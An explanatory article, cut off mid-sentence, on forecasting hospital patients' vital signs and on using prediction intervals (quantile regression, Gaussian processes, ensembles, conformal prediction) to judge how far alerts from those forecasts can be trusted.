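# Using prediction intervals to judge alerts from forecast vital signs

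## Vital signs, early-warning scores and forecasts

Vital signs are basic bedside measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, that show how well a patient's heart, lungs and brain are working. Nurses and monitors have long used them to identify patients who are getting worse. More recently, researchers have built models that use a patient's last few readings to predict heart rate or blood pressure minutes or hours ahead, so that staff can be alerted before an abnormal value occurs. These predictions are often wrong, and a single predicted number doesn't show how large the error might be. A prediction interval indicates this by giving a range that should contain the future measurement with a stated probability. Whether intervals also make alerts more useful to the people who receive them is a separate question that is harder to answer.

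### What staff measure, and how often

The observation chart used across the English health service is based on the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which lists six measurements: respiration rate, oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen), systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Systolic pressure is the peak pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts, and diastolic pressure is the lowest pressure between beats. Both are given in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Monitors also report mean arterial pressure, an average over the whole heartbeat.

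Nurses on general wards usually take these readings every four to eight hours, according to the trial protocol *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025). The Royal College of Physicians recommends taking them at least every 12 hours if all are normal, more often for sicker patients, and continuously for the sickest. Continuous monitoring is routine in intensive care.

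Periodic checks can miss long stretches of abnormal vital signs. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O’Connell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which surgical patients wore monitors whose readings the staff could not see. One in ten patients had a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least 15 consecutive minutes during the first two days after surgery, and four-hourly checks missed such episodes in half of the patients. The checks also missed more than 90% of the episodes in which oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for a full hour.

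The same gap limits any forecasting model. The monitors in Khanna and colleagues' trial stored a value every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day, whereas four-hourly rounds yield six.

### Where normal ends

Hypertension is high blood pressure, hypotension is low blood pressure, and tachycardia is a fast heart rate. None of the three has a single agreed limit. The World Health Organization's *Hypertension profiles, 2025* (2025) counts a person as hypertensive if their systolic pressure is 140 mmHg or more, their diastolic pressure is 90 mmHg or more, or they take medication for the condition. European guidelines use the same two pressure limits, but the 2025 American guideline uses 130 and 80. In a commentary, Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026) regret this difference because it makes it less clear which patients a given trial result applies to.

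Those definitions are meant for diagnosing a long-term condition and work poorly in hospital, where a high reading is not by itself a reason to act. Up to 72% of hospital patients have raised blood pressure without symptoms, according to *Management of Elevated Blood Pressure in Acute Care* (2026), a summary in *American Family Physician*. Doctors treat high pressure as an emergency when it comes with new or worsening organ damage. For the much larger group without symptoms, the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2024) reports no clear consensus on whether treatment in hospital does more good than harm.

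Low blood pressure worries hospital staff more than high blood pressure. Khanna and colleagues cite POISE-2, a large surgical trial in which more than 40% of patients had a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg at some point after their operation, and hypotension was associated with a threefold rise in mortality. In their own trial, they set the limit for hypotension at a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg and the limit for tachycardia at 110 beats per minute. Each of these is a clinical limit, a value that someone chose for a purpose and beyond which a particular system treats a vital sign as abnormal.

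### Four kinds of warning

The simplest warning is a monitor alarm, which compares the current value of one vital sign with a limit. Khanna and colleagues' system sent an alert to the nurse's phone when mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg, heart rate rose above 110 or oxygen saturation dropped below 90%. The comparison group wore the same monitors but had only fail-safe alerts for extreme values, such as a heart rate above 150.

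An early-warning score combines several current vital signs into one number. In NEWS2, the version that the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017, each of the six measurements earns between zero and three points according to how far it lies from the normal range, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more. The bands for pulse and systolic pressure are these:

| Points | Pulse (beats per minute) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) |
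|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 or below; 131 or above | 90 or below; 220 or above |
| 2 | 111–130 | 91–100 |
| 1 | 41–50; 91–110 | 101–110 |
| 0 | 51–90 | 111–219 |

A patient whose total score reaches 5 needs an urgent review, and one whose total reaches 7 needs an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. For example, a pulse of 115, a systolic pressure of 98 and a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute earn two points each. The total is 6, so a clinician should see the patient urgently, although no single reading is extreme.

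NEWS2, the standard British score, gives points for a systolic pressure of 110 mmHg or lower, but none for high pressure until it reaches 220. The Royal College of Physicians chose this deliberately because a low or falling pressure is the more significant sign in acute illness. It may point to sepsis, fluid loss or a failing heart, whereas even a pressure of 200 may result from pain or distress. A patient with a systolic pressure of 168 therefore scores zero for blood pressure, although the reading is in the hypertensive range by the American, European and World Health Organization definitions. An alert for pressures above 160 would flag many readings that NEWS2 leaves unscored. That may be sensible for some patients, such as those recovering from an operation on an artery, but it needs a justification from outside the score.

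Early-warning scores have known weaknesses. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) notes that a summed score describes the patient's present state but not whether the patient is improving or declining. Scoring each sign separately also loses the relations between signs. For example, a fast pulse means something different in a patient with a fever. A patient with a chronically high respiration rate can trigger NEWS2 repeatedly without getting worse, which is one reason NICE's *Suspected sepsis*, part of the official clinical guidance for England, tells clinicians to interpret the score in light of the patient's underlying physiology.

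A risk score estimates the chance of a future event, usually death or a transfer to intensive care. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, built one from about 38,000 admissions to a hospital in Wigan, England. Their model uses vital signs, laboratory results and other items from the patient's record, and for many of these it also uses the highest value, lowest value and trend over the past 12 hours. It produces a number without units that rises with the patient's short-term risk, and staff see an amber alert at 50 and a red one at 80. A nurse cannot tell from the number which vital sign is about to change, or in which direction.

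Anyone can check a forecast of a vital sign against the monitor when the time comes, because the forecast is in beats per minute or mmHg. In *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict the next three minutes of a patient's signals from the past five, and another to do the same over hours. But the predicted value isn't linked to harm in itself. A blood pressure above 160 mmHg may or may not matter to the patient, whereas an admission to intensive care is serious by definition.

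Wang and colleagues tested their methods on two widely used public collections of intensive-care data. They used minute-by-minute readings from 121 patients in MIMIC, which holds bedside-monitor signals and medical records from intensive care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They also used hourly readings from 2,485 patients in PhysioNet 2012, a set of intensive-care records from a public prediction contest held that year. MIMIC has grown over several releases, and one sepsis study in Muralitharan and colleagues' review drew on 22,853 intensive-care stays from a later one, so two papers that report results "on MIMIC" may have used very different data. Neither collection resembles the data from a general ward where a nurse does a round every four hours.

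### How to describe a forecast and an alert

A point forecast is a single predicted value for a vital sign at a stated future time, and the horizon is how far ahead that time is. For example, "168 mmHg in one hour" is a point forecast with a horizon of one hour. A 95% prediction interval is a range around the point forecast that should contain the later measurement 95 times in 100.

Checking an interval's stated probability takes many forecasts, because a single reading only falls inside the range or outside it. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the measured value. If about 950 of 1,000 intervals at the 95% level contain it, the intervals are calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches what happened. Width matters as much as coverage, because very wide intervals can have high coverage without being useful. An interval from 40 to 280 mmHg, for example, would contain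 nearly every systolic pressure ever recorded on a ward.

Alerts need their own measures. An alert is false if the event it warned of does not happen within the stated time. Sensitivity is the share of events preceded by an alert, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by an event. (Papers on machine learning call these recall and precision.) Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and that a system raises alerts for 100 patients, including 30 of the 40. Its sensitivity is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its positive predictive value is 30 out of 100, or 30%, and the other 70 alerts are false. A stricter system would raise fewer false alerts but would probably miss more of the 40. Hospitals care about both figures because missed events harm patients directly and frequent false alerts make staff slower to respond, which clinicians call alarm fatigue.

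In Joshi and colleagues' test data, the red alert had a positive predictive value of 60%, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 score of 7 or more. Some of that gap probably reflects the high red threshold, which they set at 80 to minimize false alerts. In their earlier validation data, a model score of only 20 performed about as well as a NEWS2 score of 7.

All these figures depend on what counts as the event. In Joshi and colleagues' test, it was death or a transfer to intensive care. For an alert from a forecast vital sign, the event is usually that the vital sign crosses the clinical limit. Such an alert can count as correct even if nobody needed to do anything. For example, a patient's blood pressure might reach 165 mmHg, as forecast, during a few minutes of pain and then come down again. A high positive predictive value therefore shows that the system is good at predicting crossings, but not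 whether those crossings were worth a nurse's time.

### A forecast of 168 mmHg

Suppose a model forecasts that a patient's systolic pressure will be 168 mmHg in one hour, and the ward's clinical limit is 160 mmHg. A system that used only this point forecast would alert the nurse, because it is 8 mmHg over the limit.

If the 95% prediction interval around the forecast of 168 mmHg runs from 162 to 174, the whole range lies above the limit. If it runs from 139 to 197, the lower end is just below the World Health Organization's systolic threshold for hypertension, and a reading of 150 an hour later would not be surprising. Wang and colleagues similarly say that, without a calibrated interval, a clinician cannot tell whether a projected hypertensive episode is a high-confidence warning or noise in the model.

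The prediction interval only helps the ward judge how much to trust the warning. Every pressure from 139 to 197 mmHg scores zero on NEWS2, so by that standard neither version of the patient is in trouble, however narrow the interval. But if the ward has good reason to use 160 mmHg as an alert threshold, it needs to know how much higher the probability of crossing it (the exceedance probability) is for the first version than for the second, and whether the difference is large enough to alert the nurse about one and not the other.

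## How vital signs are forecast and why forecasts err

The range around a forecast of 168 mmHg should be wider if the model often makes large errors. The size of those errors depends partly on the forecasting method and partly on events that no method can account for, such as a nurse giving a drug ten minutes after the forecast.

### What goes in and what comes out

A forecasting model takes in a table of past readings, with one row for each time step. *Short-term vital parameter forecasting in the intensive care unit* (Hinrichs, Roeschl and colleagues, 2024) used five-minute steps and only six monitor signals, including heart rate and blood pressure. *TFT-multi* (He and Chiang, 2024) used 15-minute steps and added 21 laboratory results, 72 existing illnesses and a record of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

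Many cells in a table of vital signs are empty because nobody took a reading at that time. Modellers usually fill them with the last value, which makes a blood pressure that stayed at 120 mmHg for six hours look the same as one that nobody checked for six hours. In *DRIFT*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore give their model two extra numbers for each vital sign, which show whether staff measured it in that hour and how many hours have passed since they last did. One of the comparison models in *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) also uses the time since the last reading, as well as how often staff took readings.

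The models also differ in what they output. Hinrichs and colleagues' models give one point forecast for every five-minute step over the next two hours. TFT-multi uses quantile regression to give three values per step, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The model in *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a vital sign will cross a fixed level within a stated number of hours, rather than forecasting its value.

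### Five forecasting methods

A persistence forecast repeats the last measured value. If a patient's systolic pressure is 150 mmHg now, the forecast is 150 mmHg for every future time. This method needs no training, and any other method has to beat it, because a nurse can already read the current value on the monitor.

ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is a standard statistical method that forecasts from one patient's recent readings. It adds up the last few readings and its own last few errors, each multiplied by a fitted weight. If the readings drift up or down, it can forecast the change from one reading to the next instead of the level. Hinrichs and colleagues refitted ARIMA for each patient every five minutes, so its forecasts used no data from other patients.

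A recurrent neural network is trained on records from thousands of patients. It processes a patient's readings in order and keeps a running summary of them, stored as a list of numbers. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new summary is (1 − z) times the old one plus z times a candidate computed from the latest reading. The network recalculates z, a number between 0 and 1, at each step. When z is near zero, the latest reading has little effect on the summary. A final layer turns the summary into a forecast. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an older design with a separate memory for information that matters over longer periods.

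The temporal fusion transformer (TFT) combines LSTM layers with attention, which weights each past time step by its relevance to the forecast. It also has a separate input for things already known about the future, such as the patient's age or a planned drug. The version by He and Chiang forecasts five vital signs together, so a well-recorded pulse can help it forecast a sign that staff measure less often.

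A diffusion model produces a different possible forecast each time it runs. In *A Transformer-based Diffusion Probabilistic Model for Heart Rate and Blood Pressure Forecasting*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2023) added random noise to real readings in 50 steps until only noise remained, and trained a network to estimate that noise. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, using the patient's recent record as a guide. The median of many runs serves as the point forecast, and their spread indicates the uncertainty.

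### How accurate the forecasts are

Persistence is hard to beat over a few minutes. Hinrichs and colleagues trained their networks on 19,865 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery at a German hospital, then tested nine methods on 2,483 other patients there and 7,477 from eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from about 200 American hospitals. The GRU was the most accurate overall, but its advantage was slight at five minutes and became large only at one to two hours. ARIMA's improvement on persistence was mostly negligible. Two other statistical methods, exponential smoothing and the Theta method, did much worse than persistence at an hour or more. Hinrichs and colleagues suspect that these methods relied too heavily on recent trends, which intensive-care staff often interrupt.

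Liu and colleagues report the margin over persistence in mmHg. They forecast mean arterial pressure in 6,046 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-IV, a recent release of the Boston records, and in 8,345 from eICU, training a separate model on each collection. Their model, DRIFT, is a TFT with a small correction from a second network that steps forward one hour at a time. The table gives the average absolute error at the end of each horizon, in mmHg:

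| Horizon | Persistence, MIMIC-IV | DRIFT, MIMIC-IV | Persistence, eICU | DRIFT, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 11.0 | 8.9 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 24 hours | 12.4 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| 48 hours | 13.6 | 10.6 | 14.2 | 11.3 |

DRIFT's error is 17% to 22% smaller than persistence's, or about 2 to 3 mmHg. Very little of this improvement comes from the new design, since a TFT with the same drug information but without the correction had an error within 0.12 mmHg of DRIFT's at every horizon in both collections.

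An average error of 8.9 mmHg is large for a forecast used to trigger alerts. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval extends about 22 mmHg on either side of the forecast. The median mean arterial pressure in Hinrichs and colleagues' patients was 75 mmHg, only 10 above the usual limit for hypotension. An eight-hour forecast of 75 would then have an interval from 53 to 97, so the patient could be well, dangerously hypotensive or somewhere in between.

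TFT-multi's reported errors are smaller, but they aren't directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. He and Chiang trained the model on intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, using 18.75 hours of data to forecast the next 6.25. The average error was 7.4 mmHg for mean arterial pressure and 9.0 beats a minute for pulse, and in patients from a second hospital it was 6.2 mmHg and 7.2 beats a minute. These figures are averages over the whole 6.25 hours, including the easy first few steps, whereas Liu and colleagues scored only the final hour of each horizon. He and Chiang also didn't test persistence. They compared TFT-multi with other models, including Prophet, a general-purpose forecasting tool whose error for mean arterial pressure was 13.4 mmHg on the MIMIC patients. Prophet is a weak comparison if persistence would have done better, and it may well have, since the error of persistence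 was 11.0 mmHg at eight hours in Liu and colleagues' data.

Chang and colleagues used the first 30 minutes of 24,886 intensive-care stays to forecast the next ten minutes. With each vital sign scaled to a standard deviation of one, their model's mean squared error was 0.42, compared with 0.63 for the best rival, another diffusion model. If the error was spread evenly across the three signs they forecast, 0.42 corresponds to a typical error of about 18 mmHg for systolic pressure. This is a large error for a ten-minute forecast, but the model had very little data, with an average of 13 recorded items per patient, counting drugs and test results as well as vital signs. Chang and colleagues also didn't compare their model with persistence.

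A larger recent benchmark has the same gap. Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, forecast five vital signs one hour ahead in 8,000 admissions from MIMIC-III and 15,000 from eICU. They rescaled each sign from 0 at its lowest training value to 1 at its highest. On that scale, the LSTM had a typical error of 0.082 in MIMIC-III, compared with 0.094 for the GRU and 0.251 for ARIMA. For heart rate alone, the LSTM's error was 0.085.

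The LSTM may not have forecast heart rate any better than persistence, which assumes that the last reading will not change. Islam and colleagues state that 95% of one-hour changes in heart rate were within 18 beats a minute. If the changes follow a bell curve, persistence would have a typical error of about 9 beats. The LSTM's error of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 would match that if the full scale spanned about 108 beats. Thousands of intensive-care patients probably cover a wider range, which would make the LSTM's error larger than 9 beats. The main test was also lenient, because the model trained on the first 70% of each admission and was tested on the last 15% of the same admissions. When Islam and colleagues instead held out whole hospitals from eICU, the LSTM's error rose from 0.094 to 0.106.

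Li and colleagues compared their model with the last measured value, and the result depended on the hospital data. They trained the model on 140,473 stays from eICU to forecast whether heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen saturation would cross its average level. They scored how well it ranked patients whose vital sign crossed that level ahead of patients whose vital sign did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In eICU, the model beat the last value in 11 of 12 combinations of vital sign and time window, typically by 0.044. When they applied it unchanged to MIMIC-IV, it beat the last value in only one of nine combinations and did worse in two.

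Pretrained time-series models could in principle spare hospitals the training step, since they have already been trained on many series from other sources. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), a pretrained model called TimesFM was tested on data from wearable devices. It explained 69% of the variation in resting heart rate and 50% in breathing rate, while carrying the last value forward explained 71% and 62%. This test doesn't show how such models would do on blood pressure in hospital. On a different intensive-care task, predicting the next day's answers to a clinical questionnaire, Fracarolli and Riezler found in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) that pretrained models did worse than copying the previous day's answers.

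### Why uncertainty grows with the horizon

A simple statistical model shows why errors grow with the horizon and why the growth slows down. In a first-order autoregressive process, each value depends on the previous one plus a random shock:

y(t+1) − μ = φ(y(t) − μ) + ε(t+1)

Here y is the heart rate, μ is the patient's usual rate, φ is the share of any deviation that remains one step later, and ε is the shock, with standard deviation s. Suppose μ is 80 beats a minute, φ is 0.9 and s is 4. A patient with a heart rate of 110 is 30 beats above the usual rate. The forecast is 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 107 one step ahead, and 80 + 0.9³ × 30 ≈ 102 three steps ahead.

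One unknown shock separates the one-step forecast from the outcome. Three shocks separate the three-step forecast from its outcome, although the earlier ones have partly faded by then. Adding up their variances gives s²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2(h−1))) at step h, which equals

s²(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

The 95% half-width, meaning the distance from the forecast to either end of the interval, is 1.96 times the square root of this. Persistence has a larger error variance, 2s²(1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ²), because it ignores the patient's tendency to return to the usual rate. With φ = 0.9 and s = 4, the results in beats a minute are:

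| Steps ahead | Typical error of the best forecast | 95% half-width | Typical error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 12.3 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 8.8 | 17.3 | 11.0 |
| No limit | 9.2 | 18.0 | 13.0 |

For the patient at 110, the interval three steps ahead runs from about 90 to 114. The point forecast of 102 is below the tachycardia limit of 110 that Khanna and colleagues used in their trial, but the interval extends beyond it. A system that used only the point forecast would not raise an alert, even though the patient's heart rate could plausibly cross the limit.

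The growth slows because the current reading gradually becomes less useful for forecasting. Far enough ahead, the best forecast is the patient's usual heart rate, and the interval covers the patient's normal range of variation. The table also shows why persistence does almost as well as the best forecast at first and then falls behind, as it did in Hinrichs and colleagues' tests. DRIFT's errors level off similarly. In MIMIC-IV, they grew by 1.0 mmHg between 8 and 24 hours but by only 0.7 mmHg over the next 24 hours.

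Real patients are less predictable than this formula implies. It assumes that the modeller knows φ and s exactly and that neither changes. If a patient starts bleeding, the usual heart rate itself shifts, and a half-width of 18 beats may be much too small.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors begin at the sensor. A loose probe or a patient's movement can produce an artefact, a reading unrelated to the patient's condition. Hinrichs and colleagues discarded heart rates outside 10 to 330 beats a minute and systolic pressures outside 8 to 350 mmHg, but limits this wide remove only absurd values, so a false systolic reading of 85 would pass. Such a reading would distort the forecast if it were among the model's inputs, and would make a good forecast look wrong if it came at the target time. Hinrichs and colleagues argue that models using several vital signs are less vulnerable to artefacts,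 because an artefact rarely affects all the signs at once.

Missing readings add to the error. When Islam and colleagues deleted a further 30% of readings at random and filled the gaps with earlier values, the LSTM's error rose by 54%. Real gaps aren't random. Li and colleagues point out that what staff measure, and when, depends on the patient's condition and on local practice. Blood pressure was missing at about 21% of time points in Hinrichs and colleagues' eICU data, but in their German data no vital sign was missing at more than about 3%.

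Even with a perfect record of past readings, forecasts would still err because the patient's own condition varies. Pain, waking or a coughing fit can raise blood pressure within minutes, often with no warning in earlier readings. Breathing rate was the hardest vital sign to forecast with every method Islam and colleagues tested. They attribute this to its quick response to pain, agitation and changes in ventilator settings. The shock term, ε, in the formula above represents this kind of variation. More training data can help a modeller estimate the size of such shocks but not predict the next one.

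More data can help when the model has seen too few similar patients. Islam and colleagues' LSTM had a 27% higher error in the most severely ill patients than in the whole group. They attribute this to abrupt changes, missing readings and frequent treatment, so a shortage of similar cases is probably only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues' weaker results in MIMIC-IV suggest that using a model in a different hospital can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues' eICU results don't test this, because every hospital in their test set also contributed training data. This kind of error is a particular problem for alerts because an interval based on a model's average error will be too narrow for the sickest patients, who are most likely to need a warning.

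### When treatment follows the forecast

Forecasts reflect the effects of treatment, because the models are trained on records of patients whom staff were already treating. Hinrichs and colleagues note that intensive-care staff usually try to keep mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, and that their networks may have indirectly learned to allow for this. A model trained on such records could forecast 70 mmHg for a patient whose pressure would fall to 55 without treatment, because in most similar cases staff gave a drug in time. The forecast describes what happens under usual care, so it would be wrong if staff took it as a sign that the patient would recover unaided and withheld the drug.

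Treatment can also make correct alerts look false. Suppose the model forecasts a systolic pressure of 168 mmHg, a nurse gives medication, and the pressure an hour later is 150. The alert may have been correct, but it is scored as false. If a system raises 100 alerts and 60 of those patients would cross the limit without treatment, its positive predictive value should be 60%. If staff prevent 30 of the crossings, the measured value falls to 30%, although the forecasts are the same.

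This can happen even in a study of old records where nobody saw the forecasts, because staff treated patients based on what they saw at the bedside. It is hard to establish how often it happens because, as Li and colleagues explain, a record contains only the outcome under the treatment the patient received. They add that a helpful drug can appear harmful because staff give it to the sickest patients.

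One remedy is to include future treatment in the forecast. Liu and colleagues give DRIFT an hourly yes-or-no sequence showing whether the patient will receive any of five vasopressors. Their tests used the treatment each patient actually received, so DRIFT's errors in the table above assume perfect knowledge of later vasopressor use. The persistence forecasts did not use this information. In a hospital, the sequence could come from the doctor's plan, but that plan might change, so DRIFT's errors would probably be somewhat larger.

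To see whether DRIFT used this information, Liu and colleagues replaced each patient's future drug sequence with another patient's. Where the swap changed the sequence, DRIFT's error increased by 0.21 to 0.26 mmHg more than the ordinary TFT's. Its forecasts also changed mainly after the point where the two sequences differed. DRIFT therefore responds to the drug sequence, but the test doesn't show whether it responds by the right amount. Liu and colleagues make no causal claim, and the yes-or-no drug input leaves out the dose.

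He and Chiang similarly used TFT-multi to make forecasts for the true drug sequence, constant treatment and no treatment. The average errors were 7.44, 7.47 and 7.46 mmHg, so using the real treatment barely improved accuracy. Predicted pressures were higher with the drug than without it, as they should be. The paper reports the difference as 3.67, but this appears to be a test statistic rather than a value in mmHg, so the size of the predicted effect is unclear.

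Li and colleagues ran a stricter test by adding simulated drug effects of known size to real patient records. They used 16 standard methods to predict the effect of a treatment pattern that no patient in the data had received. None did better than assuming the drug had no effect. A nurse could therefore reasonably use a forecast to judge where a patient's blood pressure is heading under usual care, but not to decide whether a drug would change it.

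## How a prediction interval is built

Many forecasting models don't produce an interval. *When2What* (2026), a model that forecasts a patient's heart or blood-pressure trace, generates one waveform per forecast and leaves calibrated intervals to later work. Modellers can build an interval with any of several methods, which differ mainly in what counts as evidence that a forecast may be wrong.

### Quantile regression

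A model trained to minimise its average absolute error learns to forecast the median, or 50th percentile, of the likely outcomes. Quantile regression changes the training penalty so that the model learns a different percentile. For a 95% interval, the modeller trains it to output the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are the ends of the interval. TFT-multi's 10th and 90th percentiles give an 80% interval.

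The penalty is the pinball loss. If t is the model's estimate of a percentile, γ is that percentile as a fraction and y is the measured value, the loss is

γ(y − t) if y is above t, and (1 − γ)(t − y) if it is not.

Suppose the model gives 180 mmHg as the 97.5th percentile of a patient's systolic pressure. If the actual pressure is 190, the loss is 0.975 × 10 = 9.75, and if it is 170, the loss is 0.025 × 10 = 0.25. Raising the estimate by 1 mmHg therefore lowers the loss by 0.975 for every outcome above the estimate and raises it by 0.025 for every outcome below. These changes cancel out when 2.5% of outcomes lie above the estimate, which makes it the 97.5th percentile.

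Quantile regression doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve, and the two limits can lie at different distances from the central forecast. That suits a patient whose blood pressure is more likely to drop sharply than to rise. But the method doesn't include a check of the limits after training. Wang and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee of coverage and tends to do badly on cases unlike the training data. The outer percentiles are also hard to learn because so few outcomes lie beyond them. Among 200 similar cases, only five would exceed the 97.5th percentile.

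### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats a patient's readings at any set of times as one draw from a joint bell-shaped distribution. The modeller supplies a mean function, which gives the expected value at each time, and a covariance function, which sets how closely readings at two times should agree. Colopy (2018) used this method in *Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Identifying the Deteriorating Patient* to forecast heart rate in patients on a step-down ward, where many patients go after intensive care.

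When the forecast uses only the current reading, a, it is m + r(a − m) and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − r²). Here m is the patient's usual heart rate, σ is the standard deviation of the heart rate, and r is the correlation between the current reading and the future one. If m is 80 beats a minute, σ is 9.2, a is 110 and r is 0.73, the forecast is about 102 and its standard deviation is 6.3, so the 95% interval runs from about 90 to 114. The autoregressive model described earlier gave the same interval three steps ahead, because it is a Gaussian process with a particular covariance function.

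The formula for the standard deviation does not include the current reading, a. The interval's width depends on when the readings were taken and on the model's settings, but not on the readings' values. A patient whose heart rate has just become erratic therefore gets an interval as wide as a stable patient's, unless the software re-estimates the settings from the new data. Colopy tuned the settings to each patient using the first 24 hours of readings.

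The interval is misleading if the model's settings are poor. One of these settings is the noise level, the amount of random variation the model allows for in every reading. Colopy shows that setting it too high or too low produces bad forecasts that staff could mistake for signs of deterioration. In one patient's record, some 30-minute forecasts were so poor that most of the measured heart rates fell far outside the 95% interval.

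The method is also slow on large datasets. Doubling the number of readings requires eight times as much computation with the standard method, although faster approximations exist. Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *An Uncertainty Estimation Model for Health Signal Prediction*, could train a standard Gaussian process on only ten intensive-care patients. Its 95% intervals contained about 98% of the readings one to three minutes later, but their average width was 38% of each vital sign's range. For a systolic pressure that ranges from 60 to 200 mmHg, that would be an interval 53 mmHg wide for the next minute. The intervals were wide partly because the forecasts were poor, with a mean squared error about five times that of a neural network trained on the same ten patients.

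### Ensembles and dropout

Another approach is to forecast the same case several times and measure how much the forecasts differ. In a deep ensemble, the modeller trains the same network several times from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout uses only one network and switches off a random share of its internal units for each forecast. The 95% interval is usually the average of these forecasts plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation.

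Suppose five networks forecast systolic pressures of 160, 164, 168, 172 and 176 mmHg. Their average is 168 and their standard deviation is 5.7, so the interval runs from 157 to 179. This is probably too narrow, because the spread of the forecasts measures uncertainty about the model but not the patient's own variation. For example, none of the networks can predict that the patient will wake up in pain, so all five forecasts could be close together and still be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 manuscript, dropout intervals meant to contain 95% of readings contained only 53% to 69% of them, even with the full training set.

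To correct this, each network also estimates the variance of the outcome around its forecast. The total variance is the average of these estimates plus the variance among the forecasts. If each of the five networks estimates a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, the total variance is 144 + 32 = 176. The total standard deviation is therefore 13.3 mmHg, and the interval widens to 142 to 194 mmHg.

In *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) built ensembles and dropout models of this kind. The models estimated current blood pressure from ten seconds of signal from a light-based pulse sensor. This task differs from forecasting but needs intervals for the same reason. The intervals were meant to contain 95.4% of true values, the share of a bell curve within two standard deviations of the mean. In patients who also appeared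 in the training data, they contained 94% to 97% of systolic pressures. This is higher than the dropout result of 53% to 69%, probably mostly because of the added variance, although the data and networks also differed.

The spread of forecasts from Chang and colleagues' diffusion model should already include the patient's own variation, if the model has learned it correctly.

### Split conformal prediction

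All the methods so far rely on the model to estimate its own uncertainty. Conformal prediction measures the model's errors on cases it has not seen, and it works with any forecasting model. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide past cases into a training set and a calibration set. The simplest version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) puts half in each.
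2. Train the model on the training set, then use it to forecast the n cases in the calibration set.
3. Record the absolute error of each of these forecasts and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), where α is the permitted share of misses, and round up. The error with that rank is q.
5. For a new patient, subtract q from the point forecast to get the lower limit and add q to get the upper one.

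For a 95% interval, α is 0.05. With 99 calibration errors, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 21 mmHg, a forecast of 168 mmHg gets an interval from 147 to 189 mmHg. With 19 errors, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so q is the largest error. One faulty reading could then set the width for every future patient. With 18 errors, the rank is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th error, so the method cannot give a finite 95% interval.

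If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, although a poor model gets a large q. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show that coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 errors and α = 0.05, that is between 95% and 96%.

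The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, but a hospital has only one. The true coverage of its intervals varies around 95%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for 99 independent calibration cases and about 5 points for 19. The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the calibration patients, and it weakens if many calibration cases come from the same few people.

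Coverage is also an average over patients. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are stable and 20 are unstable, and that the intervals miss one stable patient and four unstable ones. Overall coverage is 95%, but coverage among the unstable patients, who most need watching, is only 80%. Conformal prediction can't fully solve this problem. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of case without making assumptions about the data.

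*Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) notes that plain split conformal prediction gives every patient an interval of the same width, regardless of how uncertain the individual forecast is. This limits its value for alerts. If the half-width q is 21 mmHg, the whole interval is above 160 mmHg exactly when the point forecast is above 181, so an alert based on the interval is the same as one based on the point forecast with a limit of 181. Two patients with a forecast of 168 always get the same interval, so it can't help a nurse decide which of them to see first.

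### Widths that vary by patient

Normalised conformal prediction lets the width vary by dividing each calibration error by an estimate of how uncertain that forecast was. If u is the uncertainty estimate, ŷ the point forecast and y the measured value, the quantity to rank is

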